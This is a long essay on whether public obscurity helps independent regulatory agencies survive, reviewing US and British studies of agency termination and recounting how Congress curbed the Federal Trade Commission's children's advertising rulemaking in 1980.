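# Public attention and the political survival of insulated agencies

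## The argument that obscurity protects independent agencies

An insulated agency is a public body that elected politicians have shielded from their own day-to-day control. Central banks are the most familiar kind; others set electricity prices, license broadcasters or rule on mergers. The US Congress began creating such bodies in the late nineteenth century. In *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe a later wave in Western Europe, where over about fifty years governments and parliaments handed utility regulation, telecommunications and competition policy to unelected officials.

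A legislature that can create an independent agency can usually abolish it too, yet many such agencies last. According to one argument, they survive while their decisions are technical and few people notice them, but politicians turn on them once a decision becomes visible and deprives identifiable people of something they value. If that is right, an independent agency is less likely to survive if it has to make conspicuous decisions that impose losses, and decisions about releasing the most capable AI models may well be of that kind.

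### Why politicians give power away

The usual reasons for delegating to agencies are expertise, blame avoidance and credibility. Legislators are generalists, and an agency that only assesses medicines will know more about medicines than they do. A legislator who votes for a vague law and leaves the painful details to officials can also complain about the officials later. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, list both expertise and blame avoidance among the benefits that scholars see in delegation. However, Lavertu (2013), in *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, found no systematic research showing that conflict among legislators generally leads them to delegate more.

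Suppose a government wants a company to build a power station and promises it a fair price for the electricity. Once the station is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can win votes by forcing the price down. The company foresees this, so it demands a higher price at the start or does not build at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, treats it as the main reason for independent regulators, because investors can believe the promise if law and procedure bind the regulator and ministers cannot direct it. The same reasoning applies to central banks, because a government that promises low inflation is tempted to create a boom before an election.

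A government that delegates for this reason has to pick someone who will not do what it wants. Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, points out that this is odd. People ordinarily delegate to someone who shares their goals, which political scientists call the ally principle. But an official who shared the politicians' temptations would also give in to them. Conflict is therefore part of the design, and an agency that does its job will sooner or later make a decision that its creators or their successors dislike.

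The legal means of insulation vary. Jamison warns against dividing agencies into independent ones and the rest, since each has some protections and none has all of them. Fixed terms let officials stay in post when the government changes. Removal protection limits dismissal to stated causes, such as neglect of duty. The European Central Bank is a strong example. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* notes that the national governors on its Governing Council often serve fixed terms and that no elected body can remove them. An agency funded by fees or its own earnings does not have to ask the legislature for money every year. An all-or-nothing vote protects a decision rather than an official. The legislature agrees in advance to accept or reject a whole list of recommendations without amendment, so no member can remove an item that would hurt their constituents.

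### How an agency loses its cover

The obscurity argument starts from the premise that politicians' attention is limited. Lee (2006), in a dissertation on how that attention affects public agencies, reasons that attention given to one agency is unavailable for anything else. A legislator who takes on a regulator must learn the subject, make enemies among the regulator's supporters and share responsibility for whatever happens next. If voters are not watching, nothing offsets these burdens, and leaving the agency alone is easier even for a legislator who dislikes what it does.

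Then the agency makes a decision that imposes a concentrated cost, meaning a loss that falls heavily on a few identifiable people or firms. Those affected have a reason to organise, and reporters can write about particular people who were harmed. The benefits of the same decision, perhaps a slightly lower price or a slightly smaller risk, often reach millions of people who never learn of them. A politician who attacks the agency now earns gratitude from the losers and coverage in the press, and risks little. The result is backlash, which is political action to punish, shrink, take over or abolish a body because of what it decided.

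The argument's last step is that most insulation rests on ordinary statute, which a later majority can repeal. Repeal is hard in the United States because it normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, but Congress can do a lot of damage without it by cutting an agency's budget or forbidding a particular rule. Courts can also change the protections without legislation, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2026 on the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent bodies. Some bodies are better protected. The European Central Bank's independence, for example, rests on a treaty that the European Union's member states can change only together. For an ordinary statutory agency, though, fixed terms and removal protection mostly delay a hostile majority. If the argument is right, such majorities fail to form because politicians gain nothing by leading them.

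An agency's survival can mean that it still exists, that it keeps its powers, or that it keeps its independence. A researcher who counts only abolished agencies will record a regulator as surviving even if a legislature has stripped it of its main power or a president has filled its board with loyalists.

### Salience, visibility and difficulty

"Attention" can also mean either salience or visibility. Salience is how much an issue matters to ordinary voters compared with other issues at a given time. Visibility is how much press and political attention a particular decision receives. A ruling on a single medicine can lead the news for a week even though hardly any voters would call the appraisal of medicines a leading national problem. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. Lee found that scholars in several disciplines had no agreed meaning for salience, with some using it to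 mean importance and others prominence.

The standard measure of salience is a poll question about the most important problem facing the nation. Lavertu used the yearly answers to Gallup's version for 19 policy areas, beginning in 1947. In the median year, 27 per cent of answers named the economy, while the median for a group of other areas was zero. The poll therefore separates the economy from everything else but is poor at finer distinctions. A regulator whose subject always scores close to zero could go from obscurity to modest notoriety without any visible change in the poll results.

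Counts of newspaper stories do pick up such changes. Lavertu objects to using them to measure salience because they may not reflect the public's own priorities, but this objection doesn't apply to measuring visibility. Counts of legislative hearings measure an agency's visibility to politicians, but a hostile hearing is often the first step in an attack on the agency, so a researcher cannot also treat it as the cause of that attack.

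The political scientist William Gormley argued in 1986 that the politics of regulation varies with an issue's technical complexity as well as its salience. He named four common patterns, each with its own participants, criteria for choice and characteristic failings. The grid below adds an everyday example of each.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Low salience | Street-level politics: restaurant hygiene inspections | Board room politics: capital rules for banks in ordinary times |
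| High salience | Hearing room politics: a ban on smoking in bars | Operating room politics: reactor safety after a nuclear accident |

The obscurity argument fits board-room politics, where issues are technical and attract little public attention. In operating-room politics, issues are just as technical but attract a lot of attention. Complexity does affect who can take part. *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (Gormley 1983) predicted that grass-roots groups would be effective on issues of low technical complexity. But people who cannot follow the engineering of a reactor can still be frightened of it. Restaurant inspection gets almost no public attention, even though anyone could understand the rules.

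### What the quiet costs

Businesses, as well as politicians, might want to influence an agency's decisions. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist, coined the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on issues that voters ignore, where organised business has most influence. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, summarises the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

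The evidence comes from rules on corporate control, especially hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. According to a review of the book, *Quiet politics*, Culpepper traced how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan arrived at quite different rules, and found that neither the party in government nor the coalition of interests behind it explained the differences. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred. They had strong lobbying operations and sat on the committees that drafted the rules, and legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise.

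A former chief executive chaired the Dutch Peters Committee of 1997, the unions had no seat on it, and Dutch companies essentially ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance cite it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper argues that it suited the managers well, since they most wanted to keep their defences against takeover. Such methods become less effective when the public starts to care about an issue, as it did about accounting firms' conflicts of interest after the energy company Enron collapsed.

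Culpepper studied who wins fights over rules, so applying those findings to the survival of agencies is an inference, though one that is hard to avoid. The obscurity that keeps politicians away from an agency also leaves it with little outside attention except from the firms it regulates, which always watch it because their income depends on its decisions. Lavertu describes how lobbyists saw this in 2010, when Congress was passing the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the banking crisis. An industry lobbyist estimated that the law settled no more than a quarter of the details and left the rest to agencies. A consumer lobbyist expected public outrage, the consumer side's natural advantage, to fade once the work moved out of public view. The Consumer Bankers Association had stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote to prepare for the agencies.

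An agency in this position may keep its existence and its powers by giving the firms much of what they want, but then its independence from politicians is worth less than it looks. If it displeases the firms instead, obscurity hurts it, because a few organised firms can ask legislators to weaken it while no one else is watching. The obscurity argument assumes that politicians gain nothing by acting where voters do not look. This seems to be its weakest step, since an industry with money and lobbyists can reward them itself.

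### How quiet issues become loud

For obscurity to protect an agency, it also has to last. A decade after Culpepper's book, a special issue of the journal *Politics & Society* returned to his thesis. In its introduction, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, Morgan and Ibsen (2021) conclude from the case studies that salience is socially constructed, with some people working to raise it and others to keep it down. In a British poll of March 2014, only 13 per cent of adults put Europe among their top three concerns for the coming election. A few years later Brexit dominated the country's politics, and pleas that the withdrawal terms needed detailed technical work out of public view did nothing to reduce the attention it received.

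Morgan and Ibsen think that noise becomes less likely the more technical an issue is, but that scandals, crises and people who lost out from a quiet deal can still set it off. Sometimes businesses make the noise themselves. German banks that wanted looser European capital requirements campaigned in public, persuaded other firms and the unions that lending to small companies was at stake, and got their way. Noise about one issue can also keep attention away from another. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government fought loudly over immigration and culture while its dealings with foreign manufacturers continued undisturbed.

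In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, in the same issue, Culpepper (2021) accepts only part of this. Culpepper holds that immigration, trade and income tax matter to voters in most places, though how much they matter varies with local politics. That seems right, and it matters for agency design because some subjects are much less likely from the outset to escape public attention, whatever the agencies responsible for them do.

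Culpepper judges that quiet politics still thrives but thinks its foundations have weakened. It depends on politicians deferring to expertise, and populist parties campaign against that deference. Culpepper is writing about business influence, but an expert agency depends on the same deference, so it presumably suffers too. Culpepper also worries that audiences have split, with news outlets often covering different stories. This could help or hurt an agency. Most of the country may not notice a costly decision, or the decision may become notorious only among one party's supporters, and a national poll or a count of stories in the leading newspapers would probably miss that notoriety.

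### Attention as protection, and the case for party politics

Attention might also help an agency. In *Reputation and Power*, a 2010 history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Daniel Carpenter traces the agency's power mainly to its reputation for competence and vigilance. The FDA sits inside a cabinet department and a president can dismiss its commissioner at will, so its power did not come from removal protection. Bertelli and Busuioc explain that, on Carpenter's theory, politicians defer to an agency whose aims they do not share if overruling it would forfeit benefits that the public recognises, or if the agency has gathered allies who make resistance politically damaging. The US Post Office of the early twentieth century, for example, had supporters in both parties, and national politicians could not break up the coalition.

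Publicity enlarged the FDA's powers in 1962. An essay in the magazine Asterisk by a former FDA employee retells the episode from Carpenter's book. A bill to strengthen drug regulation was foundering in Congress when, in July, *The Washington Post* reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The subcommittee of Estes Kefauver, the senator behind the bill, had deliberately leaked the story. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had authorised the FDA to demand proof that drugs work.

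An agency can lose its reputation, however. In 2000, 61 per cent of Americans said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the agency had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes, that share had fallen to 36 per cent. According to the Asterisk essay, the FDA has lost an estimated 15 per cent of its staff, and its political leaders overrule its reviewers. The essay attributes the agency's decline more to a general collapse of trust in institutions and an administration hostile to experts than to the FDA's own mistakes. If that diagnosis is correct, a reputation built over decades gave the FDA little protection once people who did not value that reputation took office.

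The other rival view is that party control decides whether an agency survives, regardless of salience. Its logic is close to a theory of agency design that the political scientist Terry Moe published in 1989 and that Lavertu summarises. Interest groups that win a policy today know that their opponents may govern tomorrow, so they ask for detailed laws and insulated agencies to protect their gains. The danger they foresee is a change of power, which does not depend on the agency's recent decisions or on who noticed them. Lee reports that the political scientist David Lewis found that insulated agencies tend to last longer than others, as one would expect if insulation weakens the effect of a new president.

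Moe's theory poses another problem for the obscurity argument. If groups fear that the public will intervene, they have most reason to demand insulation where attention is likely, and Lavertu found that insulated designs were associated with issues that are salient over the long run. The agencies with the strongest legal protections may therefore be those whose supporters expected public intervention, which complicates comparisons of obscure agencies with prominent ones.

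### What each view predicts

If obscurity protects agencies, politicians should attack an agency only after it makes a decision that hurts a small group badly and the press covers it. A new government should leave alone an agency that gets little coverage. If two agencies have the same legal protections but only one makes news, that one should fare worse. An agency that politicians gutted while hardly anyone had heard of it would count against this view, as would one that kept its powers despite decades of hated decisions that made the front page.

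Carpenter's account can explain the second agency if it had a record people respected and supporters in more than one political camp. On this account, an obscure agency is at greater risk because nobody will defend it when an attack comes. Attention should hurt an agency mainly when it exposes a failure. The argument risks circularity, since every survivor can look in hindsight as if it had a good reputation, so evidence of that reputation has to date from before the attack.

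If the partisan view is right, attacks should cluster after control of the legislature or the presidency changes, and they should target agencies that the other side created or staffed. After accounting for who governs, the amount of press coverage should not help predict attacks. An agency could make a very unpopular decision under a friendly government and survive intact, while an unknown agency that had done nothing wrong could lose its budget the year after an election. When a new majority arrives in the same year as a notorious decision, an attack fits both this view and the obscurity argument, so only cases in which one occurred without the other can distinguish them.

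## What studies of many agencies found

Political scientists have followed hundreds of agencies over decades to see which ones governments abolish. Most of this work tests the influence of party and legal design. Only a few studies measure public attention, and those come mainly from Britain.

### How often agencies disappear

In a 1976 book on whether government organisations are immortal, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only about 15 per cent of the earlier group had gone. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that a much larger share had been lost. Lewis traced 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, using the official *United States Government Manual*, which lists the agencies abolished since 1933. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 no longer existed, which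 is 59 per cent, although the article gives the figure as 62.

Much of the gap probably comes from the samples. An agency that Congress created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears in neither of Kaufman's snapshots, so his method misses short-lived agencies, which are common. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, reports a median duration of ten years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable.

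Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as an agency's death. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues report in *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* that Kaufman recorded a death only when the boundary around a group had disappeared, whereas Lewis recorded one when an agency's name and functions both changed. Four narcotics agencies closed when the government set up the Drug Enforcement Administration. Lewis treats such closures like any others, even though supporters of tougher drug enforcement had got more of what they wanted. Congress rarely gives up a function altogether. When it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis's figure of 59 per cent therefore measures how often politicians undid an agency's original design, which they did much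 more often than they ended its work.

### How a survival model works

Most of these studies estimate a hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies face a constant hazard of 5 per cent a year, five close in the first year and 5 per cent of the remaining 95 close in the second. After ten years, about 60 are left. If some condition raises the hazard by 67 per cent, to 8.35 per cent a year, about 42 are left after ten years.

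A survival model uses real records of this kind to estimate how much each condition multiplied the hazard of an agency ending. It compares the agencies that ended at a given age with those that reached the same age and carried on. Agencies still open when the study stops count for the years they have lasted, so the researcher doesn't have to guess when they will close.

### Elections and legal protection

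The 67 per cent in the example is Lewis's estimate of how much the hazard rises when the president is from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. The hazard is about twice as high when one party controls both Congress and the presidency as when control is divided. A new majority in the House of Representatives made little difference by itself. The hazard rose most, more than tripling, when full control passed from one party to the other.

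This is good evidence for the partisan view, but Lewis had no measure of press coverage or public concern, so the model can't be used to test whether attention adds anything. Two of Lewis's examples suggest that party and visibility can work together. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigators looked into the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties saw the same scandal and concluded that outsiders had influenced the agency's loans, but they wanted different remedies. Democrats wanted to put the agency under a single administrator, while Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it.

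The other example is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which the agriculture secretary closed after Dwight Eisenhower became president. Some members of Congress disliked its cotton price forecasts, and the racial overtones of its survey of a Mississippi community had angered Southern conservatives. The closure seems to fit the obscurity argument, since a technical body had offended particular people, but it also followed a change of party, so this case can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

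Lewis's 2004 article covers 423 agencies from the same period and five features that insulate agencies by limiting a president's control: creation by statute, exclusion from the president's power to reorganise agencies, exemption from normal review by the president's budget office, fixed terms, and limits on how many board members may come from one party. All five were associated with longer agency lives. The article's estimates for two of these features, and for regulatory agencies, are as follows.

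| Feature | Chance of surviving 50 years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from normal budget-office review | about 60% | about 20% |
| Regulatory function | about 48% | about 25% |
| Fixed terms for those in charge | about 35% | about 25% |

Fixed terms are perhaps the best-known form of insulation, but they have the weakest effect of the five, and it barely meets the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate for exclusion from reorganisation is large but fragile, because only one excluded agency ended. Boards and commissions without these protections did worse than agencies with a single head.

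Lewis argues that insulation works, even though a new majority can repeal it, because Congress has less reason to do so. Agencies under a president's control change direction with each president, while insulated ones stay closer to the views of the middle member of Congress, which change slowly. Lewis assumes this rather than showing it, because no measure of policy covers all agencies. Agencies with fixed terms and party-balance rules lasted longer, even though these features don't make an agency legally harder to abolish, which gives the assumption some indirect support.

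The article controls for an agency's function and for the party balance when Congress created it. As Lewis acknowledges, it does not measure how much support an agency had among the people it served. In Carpenter's theory of reputation, that support would matter most, so it may account for some of the apparent effect of legal design.

### Why new agencies are not the most vulnerable

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, disagreed with two views about when an agency is in most danger. Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that the danger is greatest when an agency is new, because it has not yet built alliances. Theories of insulated design suggest that an agency is safest when it is new, because the coalition that founded it is usually still in power.

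In their model, politicians learn about an agency mostly from rare events such as scandals and disasters. Abolition is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so a politician waits for more bad news even after the expected benefits of abolition exceed its costs. An agency's risk of abolition therefore starts low, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls again once the worst agencies have gone. They tested this on 398 of Lewis's agencies, excluding temporary ones, and found that the risk peaked at about five years, though estimates range from two to twelve years depending on the method. The pattern held after they controlled for changes of party, which could also have caused a delayed peak.

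They also found that the government abolished fewer agencies when its deficit was large. This is surprising because politicians nearly always justify abolition as a way to save money. However, closing an agency costs money at first. Kuipers and colleagues studied 142 independent federal agencies and likewise found that outside pressure mattered most in an agency's adolescence. Agencies that rethought their core goals did not last significantly longer than those that didn't.

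Of the American studies, Carpenter and Lewis's comes closest to the obscurity argument, since they treat bad news as the trigger for abolition. They observe that "agencies make the news very infrequently" and that the news is usually bad. Their example is the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the highly publicised collapse of many savings and loan associations. They did not test whether terminations follow soon after visible failures, but suggested that researchers could do so by collecting data on scandals, hearings and media reports. Their model also deals with agencies that fail or defy the politicians who created them, whereas the obscurity argument applies even to agencies that competently do what the law requires.

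### Politics and performance in Britain

In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. They used budget speeches to measure how far each government's position was from that of the government that had created a given body. Greater distance did not make abolition more likely, even though a British government with a majority in Parliament can abolish a public body far more easily than a US president can. The result deserves some caution because the governing party changed only once in those years, when Labour took office in 1997.

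Regulators were significantly less likely to be abolished than bodies that represented consumers or other groups, and this difference was larger than the effect of any political or economic condition. Greasley and Hanretty expected regulators to be safer, because a government that abolishes one gives investors a reason to doubt its other promises. Right-wing governments abolished more bodies, and so did governments with heavy debts, although the American evidence on deficits suggests the opposite.

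Some of the bodies in the data were too obscure for public attention to have had much effect on whether they survived. The Apple and Pear Research Council, for example, funded research with a levy on growers. It lost much of its purpose as the industry shrank, and a review in 2002 criticised its performance. In 2003 the government closed it, despite its obscurity, and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council.

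James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, applied survival models to the executive agencies that carried out work for British government departments from 1989 to 2012. They conclude that "politics trumps performance". Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close, and the agencies that replaced closed ones performed no better. Ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, to make their own mark, and were more likely to do so when the agency received a lot of media attention. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection.

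Of these results, the one about media attention most directly supports the obscurity argument, but it supports only part of it. A change of minister created the motive to close an agency, and media attention strengthened that motive, presumably because closing a well-known agency attracts more notice. The result does not involve a costly decision or an angry group. Executive agencies also sit under ministers and exist to deliver services efficiently, so they are a poor guide to bodies that Parliament deliberately placed beyond ministers' control.

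### When ministers reviewed everything at once

The coalition government that took office in Britain in 2010 created something close to an experiment by reviewing about 400 independent bodies together, in what the press called a bonfire of the quangos. It took away the independence of 32 per cent of them, either by absorbing them into departments or by ending their work.

*Mass Administrative Reorganization, Media Attention, and the Paradox of Information* (Bertelli and Sinclair, 2015) found that the government was less likely to terminate bodies that were prominent in newspapers popular with its core supporters. The obscurity argument would not predict this. Prominence in newspapers read by supporters of the smaller coalition partner had no such effect.

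They explain the connection in a post for the Midwest Political Science Association. When ministers remove a body's independence, voters associate them more closely with what happens next in that field, and media coverage is one way voters learn that the body exists. Ministers therefore risk the most by interfering with a body that their own voters read about.

Bertelli and Sinclair also used a statistical model that estimates both which way the decisions went and how predictable they were. Decisions about bodies with heavy overall coverage were harder to predict. They suggest that the press disrupts the usual flow of information, since a minister who has read about a body in the newspaper may judge it differently from one who relies on civil servants' briefings.

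Attention, then, added to the danger in one British study and gave some protection in the other, but the two findings may be compatible. James and colleagues studied closures over more than two decades, during which a minister could usually leave an agency alone. In 2010 the government had to decide about every body on its list, so an unknown body could no longer escape because nobody had thought about it. Obscurity seems most useful when someone has to take the initiative to attack an agency. It also matters whether coverage reaches the voters a minister needs.

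Bertelli, Sinclair and Lee (2015), in *Media Attention and the Demise of Agency Independence*, compared how national newspaper coverage of terminated bodies and of the others changed after the decisions. Coverage of the terminated bodies fell, although protests by strong allies could have increased it. Some decline was to be expected, because a body that no longer does anything makes little news, but the result suggests that most of the government's choices did it no lasting harm in the press.

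### Which subjects reach insulated agencies

All these comparisons take the existing agencies as given, but politicians decided which subjects to delegate and on what terms, and they may have considered public attention when doing so. Koop (2011), in *Explaining the Accountability of Independent Agencies*, examined 103 independent agencies in the Netherlands. Politicians there write reporting and information requirements into agencies' statutes to make up for the lack of ministerial control, and some agencies face many more of these than others. Koop found that agencies had to be more accountable to politicians if they dealt with more salient issues, or if their statutes dated from times when accountability itself was a prominent issue. Both results held after Koop controlled for other explanations.

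Koop did not study survival, but the finding creates a selection problem for anyone who does. If governments turned out to abolish prominent agencies more often than obscure ones, attention might be the cause, or the prominent agencies might have been less independent from the start. That would make them easier to attack whether or not the public was paying attention.

Selection could also hide a real effect. If politicians keep the most controversial subjects for themselves, the prominent agencies in the sample will be those whose subjects were calm enough to delegate. These agencies may survive well even though an agency given one of the missing subjects would not. Lavertu's finding that in the United States insulated designs go with issues of lasting salience complicates matters further. It need not contradict Koop's finding, because a legislature can give officials fixed terms and still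 require them to report constantly. To correct for all this, a researcher would need to know which subjects politicians considered delegating but did not, and lists of existing agencies do not contain that information.

### When the threat comes before the headlines

Coverage can also result from a plan to abolish a body. A minister who is considering this may tell a reporter, the body's allies may protest, and newspapers may cover the argument. A count of stories would then show heavy coverage just before the closure, even though the coverage did not influence the minister's decision.

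Greasley and Hanretty describe press reports after the 2010 election that the new government was considering abolishing the Food Standards Agency, a British regulator that Parliament set up after a decade of food scares. The threat to the agency caused those stories. The fall in coverage after the 2010 terminations also shows that decisions about an agency can change how much the press writes about it. To test whether attention causes attacks, a researcher therefore has to measure coverage before anyone in government shows signs of hostility, and ideally separate stories about an agency's decisions from stories about its future.

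### Agencies that survive in name

Carpenter and Lewis note that a government can leave an agency "effectively dead" by cutting its budget. They say this arguably happened to the Interstate Commerce Commission and the airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, before Congress abolished them. They leave such cases out because they consider them rare and deep cuts often lead to abolition anyway. That may be reasonable for a study of how long organisations last, but it is less helpful for testing the obscurity argument, since a politician angry about one decision may want only to stop the next one.

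Researchers have started to analyse different outcomes for agencies separately. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?* (Yesilkagit 2021) treats different kinds of agency transition as competing risks. *Democratic Accountability and the Politics of Mass Administrative Reorganization* (Bertelli and Sinclair 2016) models the British review as a series of choices: whether a body should keep its independence, how to organise it, and what to do with its functions. In their data, analysing survival alone hid all the influence of conflict between the parties' policy positions and those of the agencies. Greasley and Hanretty, who found that party made no difference, might therefore have found otherwise if they had recorded lost powers as well as closures.

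The Food Standards Agency is another example of what such records leave out. The government decided not to abolish it and left it responsible for food safety, but moved food labelling and checks on food's authenticity back to departments under ministers. The agency had taken positions on labelling that went against retailers' interests. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

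## The Federal Trade Commission and children's advertising, 1978 to 1980

Like Britain's Food Standards Agency, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) kept its name after an attack but lost some of its powers. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law. In 1978 it proposed restricting television advertising to children. In 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse for a day, then prohibited the kind of rule it had proposed. TechFreedom's *Thanks FTC, But We Don't Need a National Nanny* gives the usual account, that the agency "ran amuck" with a vague power and a heavily Democratic Congress reined it in.

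### Protected commissioners, unprotected budget

The FTC opened in March 1915. Kovacic and Winerman (2023) describe it as the first law enforcement body designed as a competition agency. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a protection that the Supreme Court upheld in 1935 and reconsidered in 2026. Congress still controlled the agency's budget and had to renew its authorisation every few years. *The FTC in the 1980's*, a legal analysis, calls the three-year authorisation bill the agency's "Achilles' heel".

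In the 1950s and early 1960s the commission mostly enforced laws that protected small shops from price discrimination and required accurate labels on fur, wool and textiles. Few people outside those trades had reason to notice. In the late 1960s critics began to complain that the commission did too little, and Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Warren Magnuson, pressed it to do more for consumers. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 confirmed that the commission could write rules for whole industries instead of pursuing one firm at a time. Michael Pertschuk, who became chairman in 1977, had been the Senate committee's chief of staff and had written much of the new consumer legislation.

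### The proposal

The commission opened its children's advertising proceeding in April 1978, after two campaign groups petitioned it to ban television advertising of sugary foods. Westen (2006), in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, recalls running the proceeding. The staff wanted to ban all television advertising to children too young to understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something. For children of roughly eight to eleven, they wanted to ban advertisements for highly sugared products. The commission itself had not yet proposed a specific rule. It was asking for comments on several approaches, according to *Impact Of Congressional Review On Federal Trade Commission Decisionmaking And Rulemaking Processes* (1982), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

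The law let the commission act against advertising that was either deceptive or unfair. Deception was well defined, but a truthful commercial for a sugary cereal might not deceive anyone. Mnookin and Foote (1980) explain that the commission therefore relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents and looser limits. Pertschuk said that, legal theory aside, the commission had taken up the issue because it was convinced that children's advertising was "inherently unfair".

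The evidence of a problem was stronger than the evidence that a ban would solve it. Dentists and paediatricians shared the petitioners' concern about tooth decay. However, Ippolito, Desrochers and Kelley, who compared children's television in 2004 with studies made for the 1978 proceeding, report that only about 25 per cent of the food advertising children saw in 1977 appeared during children's shows. A ban limited to those shows would have missed most of it, and a wider ban would have affected programmes that adults watched.

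Broadcasters, advertising agencies and the makers of cereal, sweets and toys would have borne the cost. Reed's *Toy Manufacturers and Television Advertising in 1978* reproduces a newspaper story reporting that toymakers were already warning of job losses in October 1978. Millions of families would each have benefited a little.

### From ridicule to a White House deal

In *Stoning the National Nanny*, a lecture on these events, Pertschuk (1981) admits that he miscalculated politically. As chairman, he knew that the industries would fight, but thought most members of Congress would not want to side with "junk food" advertisers against children. He was counting on the subject's visibility to protect the agency.

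*The Washington Post* upset this plan with an editorial that called the idea "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". A delighted advertising lobbyist told Pertschuk that the attack had come "not from our guys but from their guy". In Pertschuk's view, the industries learned from the editorial that they could attack the proceeding, and legislators learned that they could oppose it with little risk.

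The industries reportedly raised $16 million to fight the proceeding, and the lawyer Tom Boggs coordinated lobbyists for 32 companies and associations. Other businesses soon joined in. Funeral directors wanted to stop a rule on price disclosure, life insurers a study of their policies, and the sellers of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* objected to showing a card at the door that identified them as sales representatives. In autumn 1979 the Senate Commerce Committee held seven days of hearings at which companies under investigation complained about the FTC. The House voted by about two to one to kill the funeral rule.

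The commission's supporters, mainly trade unions, consumer groups and organisations of older people, decided that their best hope was publicity about the lobbying. Nearly a hundred newspapers, including *The Washington Post*, criticised Congress in editorials. In early 1980 the television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast footage of senators championing one industry after another. Ann Wexler, an adviser to President Jimmy Carter, said the next day that 40 million people who had barely heard of the FTC until that week would now know what the president was talking about. Carter promised to veto any bill that crippled the agency. Senators withdrew or defeated many further amendments to protect particular industries.

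The Senate still voted to stop the children's proceeding. On 24 April Carter met the negotiators from both chambers, told them issue by issue what he would veto, and got them to back down on several points.

### One day without money

The commission's temporary funding expired before the compromise could become law. Lawmakers had been withholding longer-term funding to force cuts in the commission's powers. The Bangor Daily News article *Meet the man who paved the way for government shutdowns* (2019) reports that lobbyists for broadcasters and the sugar industry had encouraged lawmakers to do this, and that Carter refused to sign a bill that would undermine the agency.

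Federal agencies had previously kept working through funding gaps and waited for Congress to approve the spending afterwards. Carter asked the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, whether this was legal. Civiletti replied on 25 April that an agency without an appropriation could spend money only on closing down (Justice Department, *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act Upon a Lapse in an Agency's Appropriation*, 1980). The FTC, which had about 1,600 employees, shut on 1 May. Congress passed emergency funding that day, Carter signed it that evening, and the staff returned on 2 May.

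Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025) identifies the FTC as the first agency to close under Civiletti's opinion. The closure is weaker evidence of backlash than it looks, because Congress had not voted to shut the agency and the main terms of the settlement were already a week old. Still, the episode showed that fixed terms and removal protection help little when commissioners have no money to pay their staff.

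### What the 1980 act took away

Carter signed the *Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980* on 28 May. The table sets out its main restrictions on particular subjects.

| Subject | What the FTC could no longer do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Children's advertising | Make a rule based on unfairness in this proceeding or a similar one | Continue on the basis of deception, after publishing a draft rule |
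| Other advertising | Start a rulemaking based on unfairness before October 1982 | Bring cases against individual advertisers |
| Insurance | Investigate the business on its own initiative | Study it if a majority of either chamber's commerce committee asked |
| Product standards | Use its main consumer rulemaking power on the bodies that set standards | Pursue the subject under other powers |
| Trademarks | Before October 1982, seek to cancel a trademark for having become a generic name | Seek cancellation on other grounds |
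| Funerals | Issue the broad rule it had proposed in 1975 | Require price disclosure and ban misrepresentation and a few other practices |
| Farm cooperatives | Before October 1982, investigate conduct already exempt from antitrust law | Continue its monopoly case against the fruit cooperative Sunkist |

The commission also had to notify the commerce committees of planned rules in advance and publish economic analyses of them. It kept its general powers over competition and consumer protection, and the act did not change the commissioners' terms or their protection from removal. The ceiling on its budget rose from $70 million for 1980 to $80 million for 1982, though prices were rising faster.

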